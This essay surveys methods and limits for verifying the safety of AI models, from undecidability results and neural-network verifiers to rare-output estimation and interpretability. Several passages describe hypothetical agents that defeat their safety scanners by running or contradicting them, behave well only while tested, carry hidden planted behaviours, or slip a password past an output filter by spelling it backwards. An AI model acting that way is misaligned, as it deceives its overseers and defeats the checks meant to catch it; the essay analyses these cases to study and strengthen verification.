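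Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied the transformer, the network design behind most language models. They asked whether a procedure can determine if any input makes a given transformer produce a particular output. A scanner has to solve much the same problem to find a ticket that would make the coding agent disclose its password. They considered encoders, which read a text and return one result. The problem is undecidable for an idealised encoder that accepts texts of any length, even if the number of bits in its calculations grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. It is decidable if the number of bits is fixed, as it is in real hardware, or if the length of the text is limited.

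### More inputs than anyone can check

A question is decidable if some procedure would eventually answer it, however long that takes. The coding agent could receive any of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible tickets of 1,000 tokens. A computer testing a billion billion tickets a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

A scanner could, however, reason about large groups of inputs together instead of checking them one at a time, just as we can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without trying every pair. How hard this is depends on the network. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the input to each ReLU stays on one side of zero, the network amounts to a set of linear equations, which are easy to reason about. But each input can be on either side, so a network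 with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The proof builds a logic puzzle into a network. The inputs stand for the puzzle's true-or-false variables, a few ReLUs check each condition, and the output reaches a certain value only when the inputs meet every condition. A method that could quickly verify any network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, which people have tried to do for decades without success.

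The properties in question are simple. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) considers those that can be written as linear constraints on a network's input and output numbers, for example that one output stays below another while the inputs stay within certain bounds. "Never misuses a credential" is a far more complex property. But Katz and colleagues did prove several properties of real networks with 300 ReLUs each, designed for use on board aircraft. They avoided most of the 2³⁰⁰ cases by splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when they had to. An NP-completeness result concerns the hardest networks of a given size, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

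For transformers, the difficulty depends heavily on how long the input can be. Sälzer and colleagues found their question NP-complete when they capped the length and measured the effort against that cap. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) allows inputs of any length and studies a simplified transformer whose attention (the step that moves information between positions in the text) picks out one position at a time. It shows that checking whether such a network accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for this problem then needs at least doubly exponential time in the worst case.

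The difficulty comes from how much a small transformer can express. A network whose size grows only polynomially with a number N can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, and the shortest input it accepts can be roughly that long. For N = 10, that number has 309 digits. No real model could read an input that long, so this difficulty disappears once a developer limits the context. The remaining problem is NP-complete and can still be far too hard to solve in practice.

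Finding the circuits inside a network can be just as hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied the search for sufficient circuits, which are parts of a network that produce the same output as the whole. Finding a small one that works for a single input is NP-complete. Finding one that works for every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means considering all the inputs. This second search would probably remain difficult even for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem in one step.

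Adolfi and colleagues also found that approximating doesn't remove the difficulty. Some weaker versions of the problem are tractable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is roughly a sufficient circuit with at least one part it can't do without. But such a circuit may contain many parts that contribute nothing, so it may not explain much. These results concern finding a single good circuit, while a mechanism certificate would need an inventory of all of them.

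*The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint, argues that under cryptographic assumptions no efficient inspection can find certain behaviours that were deliberately planted and hidden in a model. This is no reason to think that ordinary training produces faults of that kind.

### An agent that reads its own forecast

Another limit would apply even to a forecaster with infinite computing power. Suppose a scanner forecasts whether the coding agent will run the slow tests or the fast tests first, and the company includes the forecast in the ticket. Let *f* be 1 if the forecast is "slow first" and 0 if it is "fast first". An agent disposed to do the opposite of what it reads will do 1 − f. The forecast is correct only if

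f = 1 − f,

and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation. The agent doesn't have to be clever, since a single logical "not" is enough. The argument assumes only that the agent reads the forecast before it acts and is disposed to contradict it.

If the company keeps the forecast from the agent, the problem disappears, because the agent's input no longer depends on the forecast. For example, the forecaster may know that the agent runs the slow tests first if it reads "fast first", the fast tests first if it reads "slow first", and the slow tests first if it reads no forecast. The forecaster can then write "slow first", hide it from the agent, and be right. It could also publish all three conditional statements, and they would remain true after the agent had read them.

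A verdict on the agent's general conduct is also harder to defeat than a forecast of one act. Suppose an agent misuses its credentials whenever it reads that it has passed its scan, and behaves well whenever it reads that it has failed. A universal certificate covers every input in its stated set. If that set includes tickets that report a pass, the agent would misbehave on some of them, so "fail" is the correct verdict. It remains correct even when the agent reads it and behaves well.

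Keeping the scanner's result secret is not enough, though, if the model can work it out for itself. Melo and colleagues describe a model that contains the scanner's code and can obtain a copy of its own code, as any program can in principle. The model runs the scanner on itself, then produces a misaligned output if the result is "aligned" and an aligned output if it is "misaligned". No scanner can be right about a model that uses that scanner's code in this way.

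An agent can calculate a scanner's result and then contradict it only if it has enough time and memory to run the scanner. Melo and colleagues point out that checking a finite computer would take a much bigger one, which they see as a problem because somebody would then have to check the bigger computer. But the difference in size also protects the scanner, because an agent on the smaller computer couldn't run the scan itself. A company could use this protection by limiting its agent's computing power, provided that it also kept the agent from learning the result by other means, such as reading the company's email.

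### Scanners that the theorems allow

Rice's theorem rules out a scanner that gives the right answer about every program, but not one that sometimes answers "unknown". Compilers for many programming languages already work this way. They reject any program that they find might mix up numbers and text, including some that would have run correctly. A scanner could likewise approve a coding agent only when it had proof that the agent was safe. It might answer "unknown" so often that nobody would use it, but the theorem sets no minimum on how often it would have to do so for the models developers train. Sälzer and colleagues note that their own undecidability result does not exclude incomplete methods either.

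Proving a program unsafe is easier than proving it safe. If a program discloses the password on some input, a tester can eventually discover this by running it on all inputs in rotation and giving each a little more time in every round. If the program never discloses the password, this search never ends, so proving the program safe takes an argument that covers the inputs nobody has tried.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a trade-off between three properties of a verifier: soundness (it never approves a faulty system), generality (it covers the full range of inputs) and tractability (it finishes in reasonable time). No verifier can have all three, but any two are possible. Checking every entry in a finite model's table is sound and general, but would take far too long. A proof that covers only a short list of approved tickets can be sound and quick, but not general.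 Testing a million tickets drawn at random from the full range is general and quick, but may approve a faulty agent.

Random testing can still support a statistical certificate. The company only has to run the agent, with a time limit on each ticket, and count the misuses. Gumbau Mezquita lists probabilistic methods over infinite sets of inputs among those that Rice's theorem blocks, but adds that it blocks them "at the level of exact guarantees", which a statistical certificate does not claim to provide.

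Developers can also build systems that are easy to check. Melo and colleagues recommend starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. In their example of a filter, the judge examines every output before release, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default answer. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, whatever happens inside the model, provided that the model and the judge both halt. For an agent that works in a loop, they propose a counter that forces it into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

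The filter's guarantee is only as good as the judge. If the judge checks the coding agent's output for the password, the agent could still release it spelt backwards. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. Großmann reports work by Ball and colleagues identifying settings where filtering outputs is computationally intractable. He raises a similar objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that gives quantitative guarantees. Those guarantees hold only if the specification and world model are accurate enough.

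A counter makes a system's behaviour decidable, but not necessarily quick to check. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for about 2⁸⁰ possible states rather than 2¹’⁰⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰. Checking 2⁸⁰ states at a billion billion a second would take two weeks. They also want few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one. A language model that worked within these limits could do much less than current agents.

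### Claims that alignment is undecidable

These theorems show that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but they leave open whether a particular model can be verified. Some papers nonetheless present them as proof that nobody can verify alignment. Melo and colleagues call the alignment of an arbitrary model undecidable, which is right given their definitions, but they also write that they are rephrasing established theorems and that infinitely many provably aligned systems exist. A developer needs to check one particular model, and can design it to be easier to check.

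Gumbau Mezquita makes a stronger claim, that verifying the alignment of artificial general intelligence is impossible even in a finite world. The argument relies on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary statement holds in every finite structure. If each structure represents a possible arrangement of hardware, no procedure can decide every question about safety across all of them. But Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite structure, such as a company's single agent running on known machines, though deciding it may take enormous resources.

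The paper replies that an AGI would rewrite itself, so a certificate of its safety would not cover later versions. It proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no procedure can tell for every program whether the modification changes its safety status. It then concludes that nobody can predict whether a program *already known to be safe* will remain safe. This doesn't follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. In that example, the property is that a program gives an answer on every input, and the modification makes any program run forever on every input except zero. Any program that had the property therefore loses it, which anyone can predict without a scanner. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it had the property in the first place.

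Other rules of self-modification are unpredictable even when the current program is known to be safe. A developer could handle these by keeping each new version switched off until it has passed a scan. Gumbau Mezquita warns of a period in which the new version acts without a certificate, but this arises only if the agent can install its own updates. Gumbau Mezquita also defines a system that has stopped changing what it computes as no longer general. A model with frozen weights would therefore count as narrow AI however many kinds of work it could do, so the paper's conflict between safety and generality is partly a matter of definition.

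Großmann uses the hardness results in a broader argument that alignment is not solvable. He accepts that they are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but he thinks worst-case analysis is appropriate because a guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. This argument conflates two kinds of worst case. A safety guarantee has to cover the worst *input* to the model a developer is about to release, whereas the hardness theorems concern the worst *model* that anyone could give the scanner. A model can be easy to verify on all its inputs even though other models of the same size are not.

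Whether trained models are among the easy ones is an empirical question. The small aircraft networks were easy enough that Katz and colleagues could prove several properties of them. There is much less evidence either way for transformers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on verifying them, all about robustness, which roughly means that small changes to an input don't change the output. It adds that researchers have yet to explore general positive decidability results for transformers.

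## Calculating limits on behaviour from the weights

A proof about a network has to cover inputs that nobody has run through it. The simplest method, interval propagation, starts from a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range in which each number inside the network must lie. It is quick and its bounds are always valid, but they can be much too wide to be useful.

### Ranges instead of single inputs

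Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁. The ReLUs set negative values to zero, so each term lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This arithmetic covers all of the infinitely many allowed inputs, so "y is never more than 2" is a valid universal certificate.

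The bound is also loose, because y never exceeds 1. One of the terms is always zero, and the other is the gap between the two inputs, which is at most 1. Interval propagation gives a higher bound because it tracks the range of each term but not how the terms are related. In effect, it lets x₁ be larger than x₂ in one term and smaller in the other. If a developer needed to verify that y stays below 1.5, the method would return "unknown", although the property holds.

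Slack of this kind can multiply with depth. Suppose a layer computes y twice, and the next layer applies the same formula to the two copies. The copies are always equal, so the true output of the second layer is always 0. But interval propagation only bounds each copy between 0 and 2, so it bounds their difference between −2 and 2, and the output between 0 and 4. A third layer of the same kind raises the upper bound to 8 and a tenth raises it to 1,024, while the true output stays at 0.

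Splitting the problem into cases can reduce the slack. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is zero and interval propagation gives y ≤ 1. The opposite case gives the same bound, so y ≤ 1 holds everywhere. But every split can double the number of cases, so a large network soon has too many to check.

Another way is to bound each ReLU by a straight line instead of a constant. Write z for x₁ − x₂. As long as z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, and ReLU(−z) never rises above (−z + 1)/2. When we add the two lines, z cancels:

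y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1.

This gives the exact maximum without any splitting, because the lines preserve the connection that the intervals lost. The lines don't always give an exact result. At z = 0 the true value of ReLU(z) is 0, but the line allows anything up to ½, and in a deep network these gaps add up too. The best verifiers therefore combine lines with splitting.

### What verifiers can prove

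An annual competition compares such tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of thirteen entrants. Each problem has a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool scores by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (about 94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that uses straight-line bounds without splitting, found 544 proofs.

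Many of the properties concern robustness. A typical one is that an image classifier will give the same answer if every pixel of a particular photograph changes by up to 1/255 of its range. Others require a network's output to rise when a certain input rises, or a predicted power-grid setting to stay within the grid's physical limits. The competition also includes the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied. The 186 problems on those networks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished, while the 2026 rules allowed under two minutes for each.

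The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists it as the largest in 2025 too. A language model with 100 billion weights would be over 700 times larger. But the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set of problems includes networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, so a proof has far less to cover than it does with VGG16's 150,528 pixel values.

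Transformers in the competition are much smaller. The two in its vision-transformer benchmark have roughly 70,000 weights and two or three layers. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and also replaced one of the standard components. Outside the competition, researchers have started working on larger transformers. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 paper that works towards a method for large GPT models.

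In the benchmark closest to the coding agent's situation, one network, with about 4,000 weights, has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's proposers took a sentence, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all these lists and asked the verifiers to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere inside it. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

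Most of these properties cover a small region around one known input, but the coding agent's certificate would have to cover every ticket in its set. Some benchmarks include properties that must hold across a system's entire range of states, but they involve controllers with two to six state variables and a few thousand weights.

How hard a network is to verify depends on how it computes its outputs, as well as on what those outputs are. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they behave identically but are harder to verify. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, although they may lose accuracy. In one set of classifiers trained this way on small colour photographs, a network trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 per pixel classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under any such change. For a network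 of the same design trained to tolerate 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. One tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Verifiers may also calculate with exact numbers while real hardware rounds them, so a property that only just holds in exact arithmetic may fail on the machine. The organisers include problems with hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report false proofs, and eventually want every tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it. Such checks would matter more if AI systems came to write the verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, and its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

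### Proofs that use an explanation

Standard verifiers work from a network's architecture and don't require an explanation of how it solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such an explanation could shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

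Each model has a single layer with one attention head, which outputs a weighted mixture of the four numbers. Gross and colleagues found that the weight grows exponentially with the size of the number. A number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller, so the largest usually dominates the mixture. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the four numbers has almost no influence.

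The researchers wanted to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy. Each proof combines a program that calculates a number *b* from the weights with a mathematical argument that, for any model of this design, *b* is never higher than the true accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by how much arithmetic the program does. At one extreme, the program can run the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it would soon become impossible for larger models or longer inputs.

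A shorter proof uses the fact that the attention head's output is a weighted average of its inputs. Suppose the input is 7, 12, 50, 20. A mixture of 7 and 12 cannot push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two could alone. If the model outputs 50 on every relevant input made up only of 50, 20 and 7, and on every one made up only of 50, 20 and 12, it must also output 50 here. The program therefore only has to consider combinations of three different numbers, of which there are roughly 64³, or 262,144. It also reuses intermediate results, and in total it needs about four million times less arithmetic than running the model on every input.

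Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time, and rely on the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They treat all numbers well below the maximum as a group and assume that the worst of them is present. They also have to put limits on sums of the form f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z. Minimising f and g separately gives a valid limit, but one that is looser than necessary, because it may use one value of y in f and a different one in g. The limit for the tiny network above was loose for the same reason. Gross and colleagues tightened the limit by moving the average effect of y out of g and into f, so that the worst-case assumption applied only to what was left of g. This doubled the accuracy they could prove with the same amount of arithmetic.

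| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two at a time, with averaging | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. The quality of the explanation also mattered. Some strategies treat the attention weights as if they depended only on the size of the number. Among proofs of similar length, these strategies gave tighter bounds for models where that was closer to true.

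Even the 95.3% bound would be too weak for most safety purposes. It allows an error rate of 4.7%, almost sixty times the true rate, so it would be no use to a company that wanted to limit credential misuse to one ticket in 100,000. It is also a statistical certificate, because it bounds average accuracy, though it rests on a proof instead of a sample.

The method scales poorly because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation of the network leaves out takes its most damaging possible value. In these models, multiplying four matrices together gives the attention scores, and the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" describes the product very well, with a strength about 600 times that of the next pattern. But when the researchers approximated the matrices one by one and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude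 larger than the real one, and the proof established nothing useful. The errors mostly cancel, but nobody could give a short reason why they must, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is none. They ran into this problem even though these transformers had just one layer and lacked the feed-forward layers found in ordinary language models.

Later work has used compact proofs partly to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a researcher converts an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed bound. A tight bound indicates that the explanation is accurate, and a short computation indicates that it is simple. The paper cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further work on the method. Even a bound too weak for a safety certificate can show that one explanation is better than another.

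### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might get round the problem of unexplained errors by estimating what typically happens instead of guaranteeing a limit for the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has been developing this approach. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each either +1 or −1. In the worst case they add up to 100, but if they are independent their sum is typically about 10. A proof has to use 100 unless it can rule that case out, while an estimate can use 10 until somebody finds a reason to think the errors are related.

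Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called this the presumption of independence in a 2022 paper. If the tiny network's inputs are random, each of its two ReLUs is above zero half the time, so presuming independence gives an estimate that both are above zero a quarter of the time. Once someone points out that the ReLUs receive opposite inputs, the estimate drops to zero, which is correct. Unlike a proof, an estimate may need this kind of revision, and it can be badly wrong until someone notices the connection. But it doesn't become useless just because part of the network remains unexplained.

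As a test case, ARC chose outputs too rare for ordinary testing to measure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 tokens that the model ranks first with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, in which most of these tokens would never rank first.

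Two of their methods use importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs that are likely to produce the rare token and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a token appears only after a certain word, which occurs in one input in a million. If the testers draw inputs so that the word occurs once in a thousand, they will see the token a thousand times as often, and they count each appearance as one thousandth. In general, if p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) is its probability under the new way of drawing inputs, the chance that model M outputs token t is the average, over inputs drawn from q, of

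(p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t],

where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs t, and 0 otherwise. The two methods use the model's gradients, which show how a change to the input would affect the score of the rare token, to find a good q.

The other two methods do not need to find an input that produces the token. The better of them, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's final activations on *n* random inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that makes the rare token more likely and one containing the rest. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the proportion of these that would produce the token.

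Both versions of importance sampling were more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which still did better than an ordinary sample of the same size. The remaining method, a simple baseline, hardly improved on a constant guess. Wu and Hilton nonetheless consider methods based on activations worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails when testers cannot find a triggering input. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Testers cannot feasibly find an input that yields a chosen output, but they can estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

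Such a method might help with a model that behaves well only while it is being tested. Developers could define a distribution so broad that every situation the model might meet in use has at least a tiny probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, without having to build a test that looked like real use. Wu and Hilton note that the definition of "catastrophic" must be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident. Their experiments are a long way from this. They drew each input token independently, which is unlike real text, and studied single-token outputs, whereas the coding agent could do damage through hundreds of steps that are each ordinary.

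Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. It makes the two parts of each activation uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, particularly when a few activations are extreme. Parulekar and Liu propose a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a chance of about one in a billion is the same as the chance of passing thirty stages that each let half the candidates through. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the rare token, copies them and moves the copies slightly, using a fitted statistical model to keep them close to activations the network normally produces.

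When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer overestimates. The new method's accuracy also depends on the fitted statistical model, and the transformers tested were as small as Wu and Hilton's.

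ARC has also tried to do without samples altogether. The 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced a technique that carries averages, variances and similar statistics through a calculation, much as interval propagation carries ranges. ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a sample-free method that estimates a network's average loss much more efficiently than running it on random inputs. The result covers plain layered networks with very wide layers and random weights, before any training. Presuming independence probably works best on these networks, since training creates the connections between weights that a scanner would need to account for. The paper also cites a 2025 conjecture by Neyman and colleagues that, for any estimation method, some method based on the network's mechanism does at least as well. Nobody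 has proved this, but if it is true, reading the weights need never be less informative than testing.

Christiano now leads ARC. He recently gave the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI risk. The podcast host Rob Wiblin later republished them and, in his introduction, called ARC's work a "theoretical backup plan for alignment" in case present methods fail completely. In the first lecture, Christiano called the existing fixes for misbehaving models "promising but partial" and said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If he is right about the timing, ARC has little time to extend its work from random networks to trained ones as large as those companies release.

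### Adding a model of the world

Every method so far concerns the numbers a network produces, but whether an output does harm depends on what happens next. The same command to copy a file can be harmless on one machine and cause a data breach on another. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which addresses this problem, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues argue that AI systems used in safety-critical settings should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, and that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe.

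Their proposal has three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The *specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is correct. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

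For the coding agent, the world model could describe the company's machines, the files on them, who can read each file and what each command does. The specification could be that no customer record ever reaches a machine outside the company. The company could require the agent to submit every script with a proof that running it respects the specification, and refuse any script whose proof fails. The verifier might then not have to analyse the agent's billions of weights. A small, conventional program can check such a proof, and the agent can write its scripts in a form that makes the proof easy.

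But the proof is only as reliable as the world model, as Großmann objects, and nobody can prove that a world model matches the world. Suppose the logs are private in the company's world model, so the agent proves that writing the password to a log is safe and then writes it there. If an employee later publishes the logs, the password leaks even though every step of the proof was valid.

A defender of the proposal can reply that the world model only has to be cautious. If it treats every log as public, the proof holds whether a log is public or private, and the agent is not allowed to write the password to any of them. The company can also compare the world model's predictions with what happens and stop the agent when they differ. Engineers already use unproven models to certify bridges, and they add safety margins to allow for errors.

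This reply is fairly convincing for files and permissions, which follow written rules. It is weaker where the agent deals with people, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of what an employee will do after reading a persuasive email. Under a model that allows for every possible reaction, the agent might not be permitted to send any email. Monitoring also helps only if it detects the mismatch before irreversible damage is done, such as a stranger reading a company password.

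## Taking a network apart into parts that can be understood

Gross and colleagues had worked out how their one-layer transformers find the largest of four numbers, so they could build a proof on that explanation. Nobody can study a model with billions of weights in the same way, so researchers have tried to split large models into parts, learn what each part does, and trace how the parts combine to produce an answer. Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind long hoped to explain whole models this way. The work has explained some individual answers well, but both teams have since put other aims first.

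### More concepts than neurons

A network's neurons are the obvious place to start. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function such as ReLU, and passes the result on. Amodei writes in his 2025 essay that early researchers found neurons in image models that responded to wheels, and others that responded to cars when wheel neurons were active below the car. When he and his colleagues turned to language models, they found some neurons that were just as easy to interpret, but most responded to a jumble of words and ideas. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

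The usual explanation is superposition. It builds on another hypothesis, the starting point of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. If the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, these directions cannot all be at right angles, so some must overlap.

Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose they have to represent three concepts, A, B and C, as arrows of length 1 pointing 120° apart:

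d_A = (1, 0), d_B = (−½, √3/2), d_C = (−½, −√3/2).

The first number in each pair is the first neuron's activation, and the second number is the second neuron's. A later layer measures how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's arrow and setting negative results to zero. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1. The readings for B and C are −½, which become zero, so all three are correct. If A and B are both present, their arrows add up to (½, √3/2), and the readings for A and B both drop to ½.

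Representing the third concept therefore causes errors only when two concepts occur together, which seldom happens if each is rare. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a layer can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. But anyone who looks only at the first neuron will see its activation change with all three concepts.

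Superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three others. In one, the network has enough neurons for all its concepts but stores the concepts along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if two neurons store two concepts along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts.

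### Listing the features

If networks use superposition, researchers must find the directions that represent features before they can read the activations. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for finding them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and Anthropic later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet.

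Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the model they want to study. Let *x* be the list of activations at one point in that model. The autoencoder first calculates a strength for each feature *i* on its list:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ).

It then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' arrows, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts e, b, c and d to make the following loss as small as possible on average over a large amount of text:

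L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where each arrow dᵢ has length 1. The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second charges a price λ for every unit of strength, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time.

The three arrows above show why the penalty on strength is necessary. They add up to zero, so the activations for A alone equal both d_A and 2d_A + d_B + d_C. Both descriptions rebuild *x* perfectly, but the second wrongly implies that all three concepts are present. Its total strength is 4, compared with 1 for the correct description, so the penalty favors the correct one. But the penalty also makes the strength too low. If the autoencoder uses only A, at strength *f*, its loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the strength is therefore 0.95 instead of 1. Some later designs avoid this by keeping a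 fixed number of the strongest features and not penalizing strength.

The loss doesn't refer to meaning, so the features come out numbered but unlabeled. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model what those passages have in common. They can check the label by having a model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Amodei mentions one feature for literal or figurative hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent.

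A label that fits the text that activates a feature most strongly may not fit the other text that activates it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that a feature researchers thought meant "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection at all. Different teams also produced different maps of the same model. Sparse autoencoders can score about as well on common measures when trained on a network with random weights, which has learnt nothing, as when trained on a real model. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature as the label suggests.

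### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't explain how a model uses them. A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas will probably answer "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have learnt only that the two cities often appear together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, uses a diagram called an attribution graph to investigate what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models.

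The researchers first built a version of the model that is easier to follow by replacing the block of neurons after the attention step in each transformer layer with *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. Wherever the prediction was off, the researchers added the difference back as an error term, so that the replacement gave the same output as the original on the prompt being studied.

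They then ran the prompt and fixed the attention pattern at the values it took on that run. This turns the input to every feature into a simple sum. If an earlier feature *s* has activation a_s, and its connection to a later feature *t* has strength w_st, then *s* contributes

a_s × w_st

to the input of *t*. For example, if a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4, and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it would contribute 2. The graph has a node for each active feature and an arrow for each contribution. Because a full graph is much too large to read, the researchers removed the weak contributions and grouped features with similar meanings.

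The graph for Dallas contains both possible mechanisms. "Dallas" activates "Texas", the word "capital" activates features that prepare the model to name a capital, and the two together promote "Austin". Another arrow runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by swapping the "Texas" features in the original model for "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A learnt association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The model must have been using an intermediate step about the state.

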